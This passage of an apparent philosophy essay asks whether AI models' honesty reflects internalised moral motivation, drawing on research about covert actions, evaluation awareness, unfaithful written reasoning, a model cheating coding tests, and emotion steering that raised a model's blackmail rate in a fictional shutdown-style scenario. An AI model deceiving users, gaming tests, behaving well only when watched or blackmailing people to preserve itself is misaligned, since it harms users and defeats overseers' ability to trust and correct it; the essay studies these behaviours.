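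Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The model is given a norm, reasons from it, and follows it in situations it hasn't met before. We would say that a person who did this had internalized the norm.

An internalist could say that the training made the models better at judging covert actions wrong, and that the motivation came with the judgment. An externalist would answer that o3 could surely have explained what was wrong with sabotage before the training, so the training must have supplied the motivation separately. A third reading is that the models learned to obey the specification. We could test this by replacing its norm against covert actions with one that permits them for efficiency. A model that had learned to follow whatever norm it was given would act covertly again, whereas one that had come to think deception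 wrong would object to the new norm.

### When the agent suspects a test

OpenAI and Apollo also found that the models' written reasoning often showed awareness that they were being tested for alignment. The researchers had causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Some simple arithmetic limits how large that part could be. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test. Then

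$$P(\text{covert}) = s \cdot P(\text{covert} \mid \text{suspects}) + (1 - s) \cdot P(\text{covert} \mid \text{doesn't suspect})$$

Before training, o3's overall rate was 13%. Since suspicion lowers the rate, the rate in unsuspecting runs must have been at least 13%. If training had left that rate unchanged and only made the model more suspicious, the overall rate could have fallen to 0.4% only if unsuspecting runs were at most 0.4/13, or about 3%, of the total. The model would have had to suspect a test in about 97% of runs, including all those in which it wrote nothing about being tested. If it suspected a test in half of all runs, its rate in unsuspecting runs after training would be at most 0.8%. Suspicion alone is therefore unlikely to account for the whole fall, though the calculation covers only these evaluations, and real work may tempt a model in ways that no evaluation did.

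A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make the test useless. Anthropic's researchers had to study blackmail in an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone in their scenario. That record is compatible with a strong moral objection to blackmail, with a wish to pass the test, and with having recognized that the scenario was fictional. The last of these isn't a motive to behave well, because a model that thinks the people are fictional has no reason to think blackmail would harm anyone.

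For the sales agent, the obvious precaution is to make the conversation as realistic as possible, perhaps by reusing real customers' emails with their consent. Running a version in which the customer admits to being a researcher would also help. If the agent lies to 10 in 100 apparently real customers and to none who say they are researchers, the difference measures how much of its honesty depends on being watched. People show a similar gap. In Batson's coin-flip experiments, they were fairer in front of a mirror. We didn't conclude that they had no moral motives, but we wouldn't use how they acted in front of the mirror to predict how they act at home.

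### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

The text an agent writes before acting may not reveal its reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. The hint had clearly influenced the model in those cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

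In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than an honest program could. The model could either admit that this was impossible or cheat with a shortcut that happened to work on the test lists. It cheated 30% of the time. When the researchers strengthened an internal pattern linked to the word "desperate", it cheated every time. Its written reasoning still sounded calm, and it described the shortcut as "the key insight".

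So the sales agent could write "deceiving her would be wrong, so I'll tell her" when something else caused its honesty, and it could write nothing about morality when the moral claim was the cause. People's stated reasons can also differ from their actual ones. A man may refuse a bribe because he thinks bribery is wrong and tell his friends that the sum was too small. In the editing experiment, we can check the agent's written reason by removing the claim. If the agent cites the claim in 90 conversations out of 100 and is just as honest without it, then the stored sentence gave it a reason to quote but didn't make it more honest. The agent might still be acting on the same judgment, held in the model's weights, and to test that we would have to intervene on the weights.

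### Changing the representations inside the model

A difference in a model's activations between honest and dishonest answers isn't enough to show that a moral claim moves the model, because the model may not use that difference. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the model's activations, and the probe got only about 1.7% of squares wrong. But the probe might have been reconstructing the board itself from the list of moves. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

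Researchers do something similar with moral and emotional concepts. They take the average activations on texts that involve a concept, subtract the average on comparison texts to get a direction *v*, and then add some multiple of it to the activations *h* while the model works:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{h}_{\text{comparison}} \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

This is called steering. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

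Yu and colleagues used this method on 14 models, with directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Like Turiel, they separated morality from convention, using ordinary social norms as the control. Steering shifted the models' moral judgments predictably, and much of the structure was already present after pretraining. They take this as evidence that models do more than mimic moral language. It is evidence that the models' moral talk has some underlying organisation. But steering changed the models' judgments, which both internalists and externalists expect to depend on moral concepts.

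A change in conduct is more informative. Ren and colleagues made models lie less by intervening on their representations of honesty. This shows that something inside a model affects whether it lies, but not whether that something is a view about lying or a habit of sticking to the facts. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, extracted a direction for each emotion, and steered the model with these directions in the blackmail scenario, which had large effects on its conduct.

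| Steering of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" | 0% |

This seems to support externalism, because the scenario and the model's instructions stayed the same and nobody gave it a new argument. Only something like its state of mind varied. In one desperate run, the model wrote that threatening the executive was its "only chance to survive". A person who thinks blackmail is wrong may also resort to it in desperation, and we wouldn't usually say that she had changed her moral views.

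Another result suits internalists better. When the researchers steered the model away from "nervous", it blackmailed more often. Without steering, it usually expressed some ethical concern even when it went on to blackmail. With less nervousness, it argued that the blackmail was justified, partly because "preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value." Prinz thinks moral judgments consist partly of emotional attitudes. If so, weakening the emotion would weaken the judgment, and we should expect the model's moral judgment and behavior to change together, as they did here. An externalist can reply that the model had already decided on blackmail and was making excuses, which people also do.

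Both sides could learn more from an experiment that tested judgment and conduct together. While steering the model towards "desperate", researchers could ask it in a separate copy of the conversation whether blackmailing the executive would be wrong. If it condemned the blackmail as firmly as before but committed it three times as often, its conduct would have changed while its judgment stayed the same. That wouldn't refute internalism, because the moral motive might still be present but outweighed. To test internalism, researchers would have to find a direction whose removal left the model's verdict intact but stopped the wrongness of an act from affecting what it did, even when it could act honestly without giving anything up. Patients with frontal damage may be roughly like this, still judging acts wrong without being moved by that judgment.

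These emotion-like patterns might not be the agent's own emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model trained on human writing will learn how fear and shame affect behavior, and may use that knowledge to predict text without having any emotional life. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern would then make the model write as a desperate character. On this view, evidence of an agent's own emotion would have to be a structure that tracks the system's own history. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts at a coding task kept failing, and faded once its shortcut passed the tests. But a novelist's sense of a character's desperation would rise and fall in the same way over a chapter about a failing programmer.

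Whether the agent is desperate or is playing a desperate salesman matters to the question of moral motivation, though it may not matter to the customer, who ends up with the wrong software either way. If the agent tells the truth only while it is playing an honest character, its honesty should disappear when something in the conversation suggests a different character. Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of edit. They would keep "deceiving the user is wrong" in the prompt while using the customer's emails, the tone of the instructions and a steered emotion to push the agent towards playing a crooked salesman. They could then measure how much of the claim's effect is left.
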